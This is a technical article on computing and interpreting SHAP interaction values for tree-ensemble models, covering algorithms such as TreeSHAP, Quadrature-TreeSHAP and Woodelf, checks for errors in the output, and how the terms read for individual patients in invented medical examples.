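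If some paths test three or more features, the analyst should also compute the k-SII terms at order three, at least for a sample of patients. A marked change in a pair term suggests that order two is not enough. The change is minus half the sum of the indices of all triples that contain the pair, so it measures how much of the old pair term came from larger groups. In the any-two-of-three rule, each pair goes from 0 to 1 and the triple gets −2, interactions that do not appear in the standard matrix. A change matters most if it reverses the sign of a pair that the analyst planned to report, or moves that pair well up or down the ranking.

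A small change is weaker evidence, because one triple may raise a pair term while another lowers it by the same amount, so the analyst should also look at the largest triples. Order three may not be enough. A pure effect of 1 among four features contributes 1/3 to each pair term at order two and −1/6 at order three, and does not disappear from the pair terms until order four.

Muschalik and colleagues carried this process further for one applicant in a German credit risk dataset. They computed terms up to order seven and found that the effects faded at order five and were almost absent at orders six and seven. They suggest using a plot of these effects to find the highest order an explanation needs, assuming that interactions weaken as groups of features get larger. An explanation of order five is too long for most readers, but the calculation shows how much a shorter one leaves out.

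When readers can use only main effects and pairs, the choice of index depends on what those terms should mean:

- The standard matrix suits questions about how strongly two features depend on each other, averaged over what else is known. Its main effects are unreliable as statements about a feature on its own if there are strong three-way effects.
- Pure main effects, from the functional ANOVA or Shapley–Taylor, suit questions about what one feature does by itself compared with the background. The functional ANOVA with a separate line for larger groups is easier to interpret, because Shapley–Taylor pair terms also contain those groups' effects.
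- Faith-Shap suits an analyst who wants a short formula that approximates the expected output for any set of known features.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) gives a polynomial-time method that computes many such indices exactly for tree ensembles, so computing time need not determine the choice. For most clinical reports, the standard matrix is a sensible default if the pair terms barely change at order three and no triple is large. If one triple is large, the report should list it as a separate term. The explanation for the patient with a fever, a cough and a rash then needs only one term, a single point for having all three.

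## Computing the interaction matrix and checking it

The interaction formula uses the expected output for every set of known features, and each extra feature doubles the number of sets. A model with 100 features has about 10³⁰ sets. Finding the expected output for a single set means going through every tree. The running time for one patient therefore grows in proportion to TL2^M, written O(TL2^M), where T is the number of trees, L is the largest number of leaves in any tree and M is the number of features.

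A tree ensemble's output is a sum over leaves, so an algorithm can compute each leaf's contribution separately and add the results. This saves computation because a leaf's contribution depends only on the features that its path tests. A path with six tests involves at most six features, and so at most 64 subsets of features, even if the dataset has 100 features. But a path with 30 different features has over a billion subsets, so the fast algorithms also avoid listing the subsets on each path.

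### TreeSHAP's record of set sizes

TreeSHAP, the algorithm that Lundberg and colleagues published in 2018, goes through each tree once. On the way down, it records the proportion of possible feature sets that lead to each branch. It keeps a separate entry for each set size, because the Shapley weight of a set depends on how many features it contains.

Each test on a new feature extends the record, because every set so far can now include that feature or leave it out. If the feature is known, the share is 1 when the patient takes the branch and 0 otherwise. If it is unknown, the share is the proportion of training samples that took the branch. At the leaf, the algorithm removes one feature at a time from the record, which leaves the sets that the removed feature could join.

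In the fever-and-cough tree, only the leaf for patients with both symptoms has a value other than 0. To find the fever's credit for a patient with both, the algorithm removes the fever from that leaf's record. Two sets remain:

- with the cough unknown, the share is 1/2, because half of the training samples took the cough branch;
- with the cough known, the share is 1, because the patient has a cough.

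Each set has a Shapley weight of 1/2, so the weighted share is 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. Knowing about the fever raises the share on the fever branch from 1/2 to 1, a rise of 1/2. The fever's SHAP value is therefore 80 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 30, as before.

TreeSHAP reduces the time to compute all of a patient's SHAP values to O(TLD²), where D is the depth of the deepest tree. Lundberg and colleagues report that explaining a model with 100 features and 1,000 trees of depth 10 took 0.08 seconds.

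The interaction values for feature j are half the difference between a run with j present and a run with j absent. One pair of runs fills all of j's off-diagonal cells, and repeating this for every feature takes O(TMLD²) time. One ordinary run then gives the SHAP values needed for the main effects. With 100 features, that makes 201 runs, or about 16 seconds per patient at the speed above.

### Polynomials instead of set sizes

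Later algorithms store the record for each leaf as a polynomial, with one coefficient for each set size. Linear TreeSHAP, introduced in 2022, uses this form to merge the records of neighbouring leaves, which reduces the time to compute SHAP values to O(TLD), but it does not compute interactions.

Muschalik and colleagues' *Beyond TreeSHAP* introduced TreeSHAP-IQ, which extends Linear TreeSHAP to interactions among groups of any size. The algorithm goes through each tree once per patient, and for pairs it takes O(TLDM) time. In their tests, it was about 10,000 times faster than a naive calculation on credit data with 20 features, but about equally fast on housing data with eight. With different weights, it can also compute other indices, including Shapley–Taylor. For Faith-Shap, this works only for the largest groups in the explanation, because the necessary weights are not known for smaller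 ones.

Methods that use polynomials can produce large rounding errors on deep trees. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *TreeGrad-Ranker*, found that the error of Linear TreeSHAP could be up to 10¹⁵ times that of a more stable algorithm. Linear TreeSHAP stores each polynomial as its values at several points, then solves a system of equations to recover the result. Solving that system magnifies rounding errors more as trees get deeper. TreeSHAP-IQ also stores polynomials this way, so its results for deep trees need careful checking.

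### Quadrature-TreeSHAP

*Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, published in May 2026, uses a different polynomial, in which the variable p is the probability that each feature is known. Each leaf has a weight R, which is its value multiplied by the share of training samples that took each branch on its path. R is the leaf's contribution to the expected output when no features are known. Each feature k on the path also has a multiplier q_k, the factor by which learning that feature changes the contribution. If the patient passes all the path's tests on k, q_k is 1 divided by the product of the shares at those tests. Otherwise q_k is 0, because the patient cannot reach the leaf.

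Suppose that each feature other than i and j is known with probability p, independently of the rest. The leaf's average second difference for i and j is then

R (q_i − 1)(q_j − 1) × Π_k [1 + (q_k − 1)p],

where the product runs over the other features on the path. Each factor in the product is the average of q_k, with probability p, and 1, with probability 1 − p.

Integrating this expression over p from 0 to 1 gives the leaf's part of the pair interaction I_ij, because averaging over p is the same as averaging over orderings of the features. If every feature arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, with i and j arriving together, the features arrive in random order. When the pair arrives at time p, each other feature has already arrived with probability p. The probability that exactly the set S of other features arrived before the pair is therefore p^|S| (1 − p)^(M − 2 − |S|). The integral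 of this over p is |S|! (M − |S| − 2)! / (M − 1)!, the weight of S in the interaction index.

In the fever-and-cough tree, the leaf with value 80 has weight 80 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 20. For a patient with both symptoms, both multipliers are 2. The path has no other features, so the pair's integrand is 20 × 1 × 1 = 20, and its integral is also 20. For the fever's SHAP value, the cough counts as another feature, so the integrand is 20(1 + p) and the integral is 30.

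For a patient with a fever but no cough, the cough's multiplier is 0. The pair's integrand becomes 20 × 1 × (−1) = −20, and the fever's becomes 20(1 − p), which integrates to 10. Both match the earlier results for this patient.

### Why eight evaluation points are enough

The program integrates the polynomial by Gauss–Legendre quadrature instead of expanding it. It evaluates the integrand at eight fixed values of p and takes a weighted sum. With n points, this method is exact for any polynomial of degree up to 2n − 1.

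If the leaf for a fever, a cough and a rash has a score of 1, and each symptom occurs independently in half of the training samples, the leaf's weight is 1/8 and each multiplier is 2. The integrand for a pair is (1 + p)/8, which has degree 1, so a single point at p = 1/2 gives the exact integral, 3/16. The integrand for a single symptom's SHAP value is (1 + p)²/8, which has degree 2. One point gives 0.281 instead of the 0.292 obtained by exact integration, so this integral needs two points.

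A pair's integrand has one factor containing p for each feature on the path outside the pair. If no path tests more than d different features, the integrand's degree is at most d − 2. Repeated tests on the same feature do not increase the degree. Eight points give the exact integral up to degree 15, which covers paths with up to 17 different features. At XGBoost's default depth of 6, the degree is at most 4, so three points are enough.

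For longer paths, eight points are no longer guaranteed to be exact, but the error is small compared with single-precision rounding, which is about one part in 10 million. The researchers tested this on a model of clothing images with up to 48 different features on a path, measuring how far the SHAP values were from adding up to the prediction as tree depth increased. Six points gave acceptable accuracy, and more than eight brought no practical improvement. TreeSHAP became unstable beyond depth 32 because it subtracts large numbers that nearly cancel. The experiment covered only SHAP values, but pairs should need no more points because their integrands have a lower degree.

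The researchers also timed the computation of pairwise interactions for 100 cases on 12 XGBoost models. On a CPU, Quadrature-TreeSHAP was 3.8 to 58 times faster than TreeSHAP on the ten models where they could compare the two, with a median of about 13. On the other two models, TreeSHAP did not finish within ten minutes. The table shows four of the ten comparisons.

| Data | Features | Trees | TreeSHAP | Quadrature-TreeSHAP | Speedup |
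|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 8 | 1,000 | 59.6 s | 15.7 s | 3.8 |
| Census income | 14 | 1,000 | 32.5 s | 2.4 s | 13.5 |
| Forest cover | 54 | 8,000 | 2.84 s | 0.05 s | 58 |
| Clothing images | 784 | 100 | 15.5 s | 2.1 s | 7.6 |

The gains were less consistent on a graphics processor (GPU). Quadrature-TreeSHAP was faster than the existing GPU program on eight of 11 models, but took more than twice as long on two. For interactions among three features, it was 19 to 26 times faster than TreeSHAP-IQ when both ran in Python. This speedup makes it more practical to check whether pair terms change when three-way interactions are included.

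### Woodelf and the interventional rule

The timings above all use the path-dependent rule. Under the interventional rule, a simple algorithm must compare every patient with every background row, so 10,000 patients and 1,000 rows require 10 million comparisons. Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, avoid this with an algorithm called Woodelf, which handles both rules.

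Woodelf compares the patient and the background row at each test on the path to a leaf:

- if only the patient's value passes the test, that feature must be known for the hybrid to reach the leaf;
- if only the background value passes, the feature must be unknown;
- if both pass, the test adds no condition;
- if neither passes, no hybrid can reach the leaf.

In their example, the path to a leaf with value 4 requires an age below 55, a sugar level of at least 75 and a cholesterol level below 210. The patient is 35, with a sugar level of 60 and cholesterol of 200. The background person is 60, with a sugar level of 80 and cholesterol of 180. A hybrid reaches the leaf only if age is known and sugar is unknown. The expected output from this leaf is therefore 4 when only age is known and 0 otherwise. The interaction between age and sugar is 0 − 4 − 0 + 0 = −4.

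Many background rows pass and fail the same tests, so Woodelf counts the rows with each pass/fail pattern instead of processing each row separately. A path with six tests has at most 64 patterns, even with millions of rows. Woodelf combines these counts into a lookup table for each leaf, then looks up the leaf's contribution using only the patient's pattern.

Computing all pairwise interactions for n patients and m background rows takes O(mTL + nTLD² + TL3^D D²) time. The last term does not depend on n or m, but its 3^D factor triples with each extra level of depth, from 729 at depth 6 to about 43 million at depth 16. Nadel and Wettenstein acknowledge that other algorithms may be faster for very deep trees or small datasets.

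Woodelf was tested on network intrusion data with about 3 million cases and 4.9 million background rows, using 100 trees of depth 6. It computed all the interventional interactions in 262 seconds on a CPU. The best earlier algorithm would have taken an estimated 105 minutes.

The next table compares the time for one patient's pair interactions, except for Linear TreeSHAP, where it gives the time for SHAP values.

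| Algorithm | What it computes | Rule for absent features | Time per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP, repeated for each feature | SHAP values and pairs | path-dependent | O(TMLD²) |
| Linear TreeSHAP | SHAP values | path-dependent | O(TLD) |
| TreeSHAP-IQ | groups of any size | path-dependent | O(TLDM) |
| Quadrature-TreeSHAP | groups of any size | path-dependent | O(TLd) |
| Woodelf | SHAP values and pairs | path-dependent or interventional | O(TLD²), plus preparation |

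The running time of Quadrature-TreeSHAP depends on d, the number of different features on a path, instead of M, the number in the dataset. This helps with shallow trees trained on many features. The formulas leave out constant factors, such as the eight evaluation points, so they show how the time grows but not which program is faster on a particular model.

### Software as of December 2026

XGBoost adopted Quadrature-TreeSHAP in version 3.3.0, according to its release notes, *3.3.0 (Jun 17, 2026)*. The release also added exact interactions for models whose leaves hold several outputs, on both CPUs and GPUs (XGBoost, 2026). The latest version is 3.4.1, described in *3.4.1 Patch Release (Aug 14, 2026)*. As in earlier versions, users get the interaction matrix by calling the model's "predict" function with "pred_interactions=True". The result follows the path-dependent rule.

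The shap package supports XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and most tree models from scikit-learn. For path-dependent explanations of XGBoost models, it calls XGBoost's own code, so upgrading XGBoost also speeds up shap.

Analysts should use shap for interactions only with the path-dependent rule. SHAP's documentation describes both rules for the tree explainer but does not specify which ones its interaction function accepts. Nadel and Wettenstein list interventional interactions as unavailable in shap, and the release notes up to version 0.52.0 do not mention adding them. The default setting, "auto", switches to the interventional rule when given background data, so analysts who want interactions should create the explainer without it.

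The shapiq library provides TreeSHAP-IQ, which computes interactions for pairs and larger groups of features. The Woodelf Python package computes interventional pair interactions. Its formulas give the whole pair interaction, which is twice the value in one cell of the matrix from shap or XGBoost.

### Five checks on the result

Analysts should check a new setup before interpreting its output. The simplest check is whether Φ_ij equals Φ_ji, apart from rounding. The original TreeSHAP method computes these two cells in different runs, so a clear difference between them reveals an error. Symmetry is weaker evidence of correctness with Woodelf, which computes each pair once and uses the result for both cells.

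Next, each row should add up to the feature's SHAP value, which the analyst should obtain from a separate call. A mismatch can reveal that the two calls used different patients, a different column order or a different number of trees. Wrong interaction values don't cause a mismatch, because the software calculates each main effect by subtracting the feature's interactions from its SHAP value. If a program failed to halve the fever–cough interaction, it would put 20 in each off-diagonal cell instead of 10. The main effects would fall from 20 to 10, and both rows would still add up to 30.

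The third check is that the sum of all the matrix entries plus the average output should equal the model's raw output for the same patient, on the scale used for the explanation. XGBoost's matrix already includes the average in its extra corner cell. The shap package can run this check automatically for SHAP values, but its documentation lists no such option for interactions, so the analyst has to add up the matrix.

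Such errors do occur. SHAP's release notes since 2024 list fixes for wrong interactions for CatBoost regression models, wrong SHAP values for missing data with newer versions of scikit-learn, and incorrect totals for multiclass models on GPUs. A discrepancy of 0.00001 in log-odds may be only rounding, but one of 0.01 needs an explanation.

The fourth check is that two features that never appear on the same path have an interaction of zero, apart from rounding. If no path tests both i and j, then at every leaf at least one of them has a multiplier of 1, so the product (q_i − 1)(q_j − 1) is always 0. The analyst can find these pairs by listing the features on each path. If one tree tests only fever and cough and another tests only age and blood pressure, four of the six pairs must have zero interaction. This holds for both the path-dependent and interventional rules, on the scale where the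 trees' outputs are added. Two features that share a path can also have a zero interaction if the contributions of different leaves cancel.

The program that did not halve the interaction would pass all four of these checks. To catch its error, the analyst has to recompute the matrix by brute force on a small model. A model with five features has only 32 sets of features, and a short function can compute the expected output for each set under the path-dependent rule. The analyst then puts these values into the interaction formula and compares every cell with the software's output.

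The small model should include complications that the real model has, such as a feature that appears twice on a path. Suppose a tree first tests whether age is above 50, then whether the patient has a fever, and then whether age is above 70. Half of the training samples pass the first test, half of those pass the second, and 40% of those pass the third. The leaf reached by passing all three tests has a value of 10, and every other leaf has a value of 0.

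| What is known | Expected output, aged 75 with a fever | Expected output, aged 60 with a fever |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 1 |
| age | 5 | 0 |
| fever | 2 | 2 |
| both | 10 | 0 |
| Pair interaction | 4 | −1 |

For the 75-year-old, the correct matrix has main effects of 4 for age and 1 for fever, with 2 in each off-diagonal cell. The entries sum to 9, which is the prediction of 10 minus the average of 1. A program that doesn't halve the interaction would put 4 in each off-diagonal cell. The leaf formula gives the same interaction as brute force. The leaf's weight is 1, age has a multiplier of 1/(0.5 × 0.4) = 5 and fever has a multiplier of 2, so the interaction is 1 × (5 − 1) × (2 − 1) = 4.

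A brute-force test should also include missing values and categorical features if the real model uses them. For models too large for brute force, an analyst can compare the results of two independent algorithms. Quadrature-TreeSHAP reports such a comparison for SHAP values on nine models, where its results differed from those of Li and colleagues' algorithm by less than 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

### Storage

The number of cells in the matrices for a whole dataset is the number of patients times the square of the number of features. With 10,000 patients and 100 features, this is 100 million cells, or 400 megabytes in single precision. Models with several outputs need a separate matrix for each. Nadel and Wettenstein also used a fraud dataset with 472,432 cases and 397 features. Its full matrices would take about 298 gigabytes, but their computer had 50 gigabytes of memory.

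Because the matrix is symmetric, storing only the diagonal and one triangle halves the space. If few pairs of features share a path, storing only those pairs may save much more. An analyst can also process the patients in batches, keeping each patient's values for the pairs of interest and only running averages for the others. The checks on row sums and totals need the full matrix, so the analyst should run them on each batch before discarding anything.

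### Categories split into several columns

One-hot encoding turns a categorical feature into one yes-or-no column for each possible value. If one of 20 features is a hospital code with 50 values, the model has 69 columns and each patient's matrix grows from 400 cells to 4,761. The fraud dataset's 397 features include columns created this way.

The extra cells are hard to interpret. An interaction between "hospital A" and "hospital B" reflects how the analyst encoded the category, because no patient is in both hospitals. The interventional rule also produces impossible hybrids. If the patient is in hospital A and the background person is in hospital B, the hybrid is in both hospitals when only the first column is known, and in neither when only the second is known.

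It is better to treat all the columns of a category as one feature that is either known or unknown. In a brute-force calculation, the analyst reveals the columns together. In the leaf formula, the category's multiplier is the product of its columns' multipliers, just as for a feature that the path tests more than once.

If the software has produced a matrix with separate columns for one category, the analyst can add up the cells within the category to get its main effect, and the cells linking it to another feature to get their interaction. The total stays correct, but the individual terms may be approximate. The category's main effect can be wrong if two of its columns interact jointly with another feature, as may happen when a path tests for hospital A and then for hospital B. Its interaction with another feature can be wrong if an effect involves at least two of its columns and at least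 two other features.

XGBoost can avoid the problem by splitting directly on categories, which gives each categorical feature a single row in the matrix. Version 3.3.0 enabled this by default. Other software may not support such models. The shap package added support for categorical splits in version 0.49.0, but its GPU explainer still rejects some XGBoost models that use them. Quadrature-TreeSHAP reports that the TreeSHAP-IQ program available for its comparison could not read these splits. XGBoost's own interaction function is therefore the simplest choice for a model with categorical splits.

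## Reading the interaction terms for one patient

A matrix can mislead its reader even if it passes every check. A doctor usually wants to know how much one finding, such as high blood pressure, matters for this patient, but no single cell contains that number. The doctor may also want to know why the finding matters more or less than usual, but quite different reasons can produce the same pair interaction.

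### High blood pressure in a younger and an older patient

Suppose a model predicts a disease from two yes-or-no features:

log-odds = −2 + 0.5H − 1.5Y + 1.0HY.

In this invented example, H is 1 for patients with high blood pressure, and Y is 1 for patients under 50. In the reference population, 25% of people have high blood pressure and 50% are under 50, independently of each other, so the average log-odds are −2.5. The next section covers the pattern between blood pressure and age in real data.

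| | Normal blood pressure | High blood pressure | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | −3.5 (risk 2.9%) | −2.0 (risk 11.9%) | 1.5 |
| 50 or over | −2.0 (risk 11.9%) | −1.5 (risk 18.2%) | 0.5 |

High blood pressure adds three times as much to the log-odds for a younger patient as for an older one. The next table gives explanations of the predictions for two patients with high blood pressure, one from each age group.

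| | Younger patient | Older patient |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect of blood pressure | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Main effect of age | −0.625 | 0.625 |
| Pair interaction | 0.375 | −0.375 |
| Prediction minus average | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| SHAP value of blood pressure | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Main effect of blood pressure plus whole interaction | 1.125 | 0.375 |
| Fall in log-odds if H changes to 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

As in the fever-and-cough tree, the main effect does not depend on the other feature, so it is the same for both patients. Adding the whole interaction to the main effect gives the change from learning about the high blood pressure after the patient's age. This change is 1.125 for the younger patient and 0.375 for the older one, the same threefold ratio as in the model.

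The SHAP values, 0.94 and 0.56, understate this ratio because each includes only half of the interaction. A reader who compared them would think that high blood pressure matters only 1.7 times as much for the younger patient. A reader can make the same mistake with the matrix from shap or XGBoost by adding only one of the two off-diagonal cells to the main effect.

High blood pressure raises the older patient's log-odds by 0.5, even though the interaction is negative. The negative sign means that this rise is smaller than it would be for someone of unknown age, and it should not be read as evidence that high blood pressure is protective.

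Each of these sums describes one feature, and they do not add up to the prediction because each interaction counts towards both of its features. For the younger patient, the sum is 1.125 for blood pressure and −0.625 + 0.375 = −0.25 for age. These total 0.875, but the prediction is only 0.5 above the average.

### Why the sum is still a comparison with an average patient

Changing H to 0 lowers the younger patient's log-odds by 1.5, which is more than the sum of 1.125. The sum is relative to people of the same age whose blood pressure follows the reference population, and a quarter of that population also has high blood pressure. Only the other 75% differ from the patient, so the sum is 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125. If half of the reference population had high blood pressure, the sums would fall to 0.75 and 0.25 for the same model.

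For a yes-or-no feature, an analyst can undo this by dividing by the share of the reference population that lacks the feature, or by using a background of people with normal blood pressure, which gives sums of exactly 1.5 and 0.5. Neither method works as well for a continuous measurement. The sum for a systolic pressure of 150 compares it with everyone else's pressure, so it doesn't measure the effect of a particular reduction, such as from 150 to 130. The simplest solution is to change the input and run the model again. The interaction terms can then help identify which of the patient's other features make the change in the prediction large or small.

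With more than two features, the sum includes blood pressure's whole interaction with each other feature. Under the interventional rule, the sum exactly matches the comparison with an average patient if no three features interact. In the earlier example of a fever, a cough and a rash, the sum for the fever is −1/6 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 5/6, but removing the fever would lower the score by 1.

The threefold ratio also applies only to log-odds. In probability, high blood pressure adds 9.0 percentage points for the younger patient and 6.3 for the older one, a ratio of 1.4. The older patient has the higher risk in either case.

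### The same interaction from "either" and "both"

A negative interaction can mean that another feature already has the same effect on the output, or that another feature prevents this one from having an effect. Oh illustrates this with two simple rules. Suppose one model raises an alarm, with an output of 1, if either of two test results is high, and another does so only if both are high. Each result is high in half of all patients, independently of the other. The table explains the first model's output for a patient with two high results and the second model's output for a patient with only the first result high.

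| | Either result is enough, both high | Both results necessary, only the first high |
|---|---|---|
| Average output | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Main effect of first result | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Main effect of second result | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Pair interaction | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Output | 1 | 0 |

The first result has the same main effect, interaction and SHAP value (0.125) in both columns. Its main effect and the whole interaction add up to 0, so changing the first result alone would not change either patient's output, though for different reasons. In the left-hand column, the second result is enough to keep the alarm on. In the right-hand column, the alarm is off because the second result is not high, and the first result would determine the output if the second were high.

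The full matrix distinguishes the two cases because the main effect of the second result has opposite signs in them. A reader who looks only at the first result and its interaction would miss this. The earlier patient with a fever and no cough is an example of the right-hand column, because the missing cough removed the fever's effect on the prediction.

### Six labels for how a feature acts

In August 2026, Oh proposed a taxonomy that puts such differences into words. It uses three quantities for each feature:

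- the standalone effect, which is the average change from giving background patients this patient's value for the feature;
- the in-context effect, which is the average change from replacing the feature's value with background values while the patient's other features stay the same;
- the effect of the remaining features, which is the average change from giving background patients all of this patient's values except the one in question.

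A feature's in-context effect minus its standalone effect is its interaction with the patient's other features. For the younger patient with high blood pressure, blood pressure has a standalone effect of 0.75 and an in-context effect of 1.125, and the remaining feature, age, has an effect of −0.625. The next table lists the labeling rules in order, and the first rule that fits determines the label.

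| Label | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Both the standalone and in-context effects are negligible | A feature that the model ignores |
| Standalone | The two effects are about the same | One term in a plain sum |
| Reversed | The two effects have opposite signs | x₁ in 2x₁ − 3x₁x₂ when x₂ is high |
| Amplified | The in-context effect is larger | "Both necessary", with both conditions met |
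| Redundant | The in-context effect is smaller, and the remaining features make up at least half of the loss | "Either is enough", with both conditions met |
| Gated | The in-context effect is smaller, and the remaining features do not make up for it | "Both necessary", with the other condition unmet |

In the "reversed" example, both features are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Raising x₁ by 1 adds 0.5 to the output on average, but subtracts 0.7 when x₂ is 0.9.

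By these rules, high blood pressure is amplified in the younger patient and redundant in the older one. The older patient's age reduces the effect of high blood pressure by 0.375 but adds 0.625 to the prediction by itself. "Redundant" is too strong, since high blood pressure still has an in-context effect of 0.375. A report that uses these labels should therefore print the effects beside them.

Oh treats an effect as negligible when it is below a tenth of the standard deviation of the model's outputs, although users can choose another threshold. To measure how stable a label is, Oh resamples the background patients 300 times and reports how often the most common label appears.

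For classifiers, Oh explains the probability of the class the model predicts. For a patient with a 12% risk of disease, it explains the probability of staying healthy, so a feature that raises the risk has a negative effect. The choice of class changes the signs of the effects but not the labels.

### How well the labels work

Oh tested the labels on data simulated from formulas, such as "either" and "both" rules, that determined the right answers. The tests used random forests, XGBoost models and neural networks, and the question in each case was how the first feature acted. For comparison, Oh derived labels from k-SII main effects and pairwise interactions, with different amounts of extra information.

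| Information used | Amplified | Redundant | Gated | Reversed | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The feature's main effect and pair interaction | 99% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 49–50% |
| The same, plus the sign of the other feature's main effect | 99% | 99% | 75% | 100% | 91–94% |
| The same, plus the sign of the total attribution of all other features | 98% | 89% | 73% | 100% | 88–91% |
| Oh's three effects | 98% | 74% | 76% | 100% | 86–88% |

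In the table, labels based on signs and sizes alone were right for 0% of redundant cases and 0% of gated ones. Guessing between the two would have scored higher, so this version presumably had no way of assigning either label. The matrix already contained the missing information, which was the sign of the partner's main effect. With it, labels from SHAP interaction values for trees were right in 94% of cases.

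When a pair interaction in a matrix works against a feature's main effect, the sign of the other feature's main effect can suggest why. If both main effects have the same sign, the two features probably substitute for each other. If the signs are opposite, the other feature is probably suppressing the first one's effect. This check is less reliable when a feature has several strong partners. Oh's method doesn't require the user to know the partner, but it was slightly less precise than dedicated indices at finding which pairs interact.

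The labels depend on the threshold below which an effect counts as negligible. In another test, the labels from fitted models agreed with those from the true formulas in about 95% of cases at the default threshold. When the threshold was ten times smaller, agreement fell to 60–70%, because tree models and neural networks produce many small interactions that are not in the formula. Confidence from the resampling averaged 98% for correct labels and 78% for incorrect ones, so lower confidence was some indication of error.

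Oh used real data to test whether a feature's SHAP value for one person or case already shows how the feature acts. Oh paired SHAP values from the same dataset that had the same sign and differed by at most 10%, then compared the labels describing how each feature acted. Between 45% and 57% of the pairs had different labels, depending on the dataset. In two wines, for example, alcohol had SHAP values of 0.170 and 0.175, but it acted alone in the first and was amplified in the second.

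The test left out inactive features and uncertain labels, which removed about three quarters of the items. The result therefore applies to features with a clear effect, the ones a reader is most likely to look at. It also relies on Oh's definitions. It shows that SHAP values omit this information, but it does not show that readers would make better decisions with it, because Oh did not test the labels on users.

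### Smoking and a body mass index of 30

Oh's clearest medical example is a random forest that predicts insurance charges, trained on a dataset of 1,338 people. For the smokers among 50 test cases, smoking had an average standalone effect of about $18,800. Its interaction with the person's other features changed sign at a BMI of 30, the usual threshold for obesity.

| Smokers | Standalone effect | Average interaction | In-context effect |
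|---|---|---|---|
| BMI of 30 or more | about $18,800 | +$7,198 | about $26,000 |
| BMI below 30 | about $18,800 | −$8,804 | about $10,000 |

Smoking therefore raised the predicted charge about 2.6 times as much for smokers with obesity as for other smokers. The interaction in the table is with all other features combined, so it isn't enough to identify BMI as the cause. In Oh's pairwise calculations, smoking and BMI had by far the strongest interaction, averaging $3,464 in absolute value across 30 test cases. The next strongest, between age and number of children, averaged $899.

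As a check, Oh switched each person's smoking status and ran the model again. The resulting changes in prediction had a correlation of 0.96 with the in-context effects. This is weaker support than it seems, because the two quantities are almost the same by definition. A smoker's in-context effect is the change from switching multiplied by the share of non-smokers in the background, just as 1.125 was 75% of 1.5 in the blood pressure example. The check shows that the calculation works, but not that the model is right about smokers. Oh notes that the pattern describes the fitted model and is not a causal claim about medical costs.

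### Displays for one patient

The matrix is the most complete display of main effects and pairs, but it is hard to read when there are many features. It is better suited to an analyst checking the calculation than to a doctor with a patient.

A waterfall chart starts at the average prediction and adds one bar at a time until it reaches the patient's prediction. With a separate bar for each pair, the chart for the younger patient would be:

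- average: −2.5;
- high blood pressure: +0.75, giving −1.75;
- age under 50: −0.625, giving −2.375;
- high blood pressure and age together: +0.375, giving −2.0.

The reader can see that the terms add up, and each interaction appears once at its full size. But with many features there are too many bars, so the chart has to combine the small terms into one, which may hide many interactions that cancel each other out.

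In some waterfall charts, the bar for a pair includes both main effects as well as the interaction. Gosiewska and Biecek (2019), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, explain a random forest's prediction that a two-year-old boy in second class would survive the sinking of the Titanic. If their method adds class before age, second class lowers his chance by 6.6 percentage points, but if it adds age first, second class raises it by 48 points. They therefore combine age and class, main effects included, into one bar of 53.5 points, though they acknowledge that separating the effects would be desirable. In the blood pressure example, a combined bar would be +0.5 for the younger patient and +1.0 for the older one. A reader might conclude that high blood pressure matters more for the older patient, when in fact the bar is larger because of age.

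Combining features can make sense when a short explanation is the priority. In *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024) divide the features into groups whose members interact strongly and give each group one term. A combined term is less misleading if the display labels it as the joint effect of the whole group.

A network plot draws each feature as a circle and each interaction as a line between two circles. In shapiq's version, wider lines show stronger interactions, with red for positive and blue for negative. Readers can easily find a feature with many partners, which is difficult in a long waterfall. Reading exact values from line widths is harder, as is checking that the terms add up to the prediction. A plot with many features also needs filtering. *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) filters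 networks that describe a whole model by showing only the pairs with strong interactions.

An UpSet plot can include a large joint effect of three features. As *HyperSHAP* (2025) explains, this plot has a row of bars in order of size, with dots under each bar to show which features it combines. A bar for fever, cough and rash would have three dots.

Every display's caption should state whether a pair term is the whole interaction or half of it. The plotting package shapviz doubles SHAP interaction values but leaves main effects unchanged, according to its *basic use* documentation. A shapviz plot would therefore show the younger patient's interaction as 0.375, while a cell in shap's matrix would show 0.19.

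### Whether people can read these displays

The available studies suggest that many people find interaction displays difficult. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of explanations for end users, only a few participants could correctly interpret a heatmap of two interacting features. Participants also wanted to choose which pairs of features to examine.

Machine-learning experts had trouble too. In *FINCH*, Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke (2025) tested a tool that draws the prediction as a curve and updates the curve as the user adds more of a case's features. One optional view separates the main effect of a newly added feature from its interaction with the earlier ones. All five experts struggled with this view, though three eventually felt they understood it. They found the rest of the tool easier, and the tool as a whole had a usability score of 82 out of 100. All five often changed a feature's value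 to see how the prediction changed.

Showing a feature's effect separately for each group may be easier to understand than showing a main effect and an interaction. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested this by asking 25 participants, from novices to machine-learning experts, how the time of day affected predicted bicycle rentals. They answered more accurately when they saw a separate curve for each set of conditions than when they saw a main-effect curve and heatmaps. This was also true among the 13 who rated themselves advanced or expert. However, the researchers did not balance the order of the displays or the datasets, so practice or an easier dataset may explain part of the difference.

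For the two patients with high blood pressure, the equivalent display would show +1.5 for people under 50 and +0.5 for older people. This leaves out the comparison with the average, but it gives the doctor a direct answer.

Research with clinicians has focused on simpler displays. For *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands, who generally preferred a SHAP bar chart with one bar per feature to counterfactual explanations and sets of rules. They found the chart quick to read, but one called such a simple explanation almost "not believable" for complex decisions, which is a reason to show a large interaction when there is one. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular professionals also liked SHAP bars, but several needed a brief explanation of the axis labels and units, and an interaction term would need a longer one.

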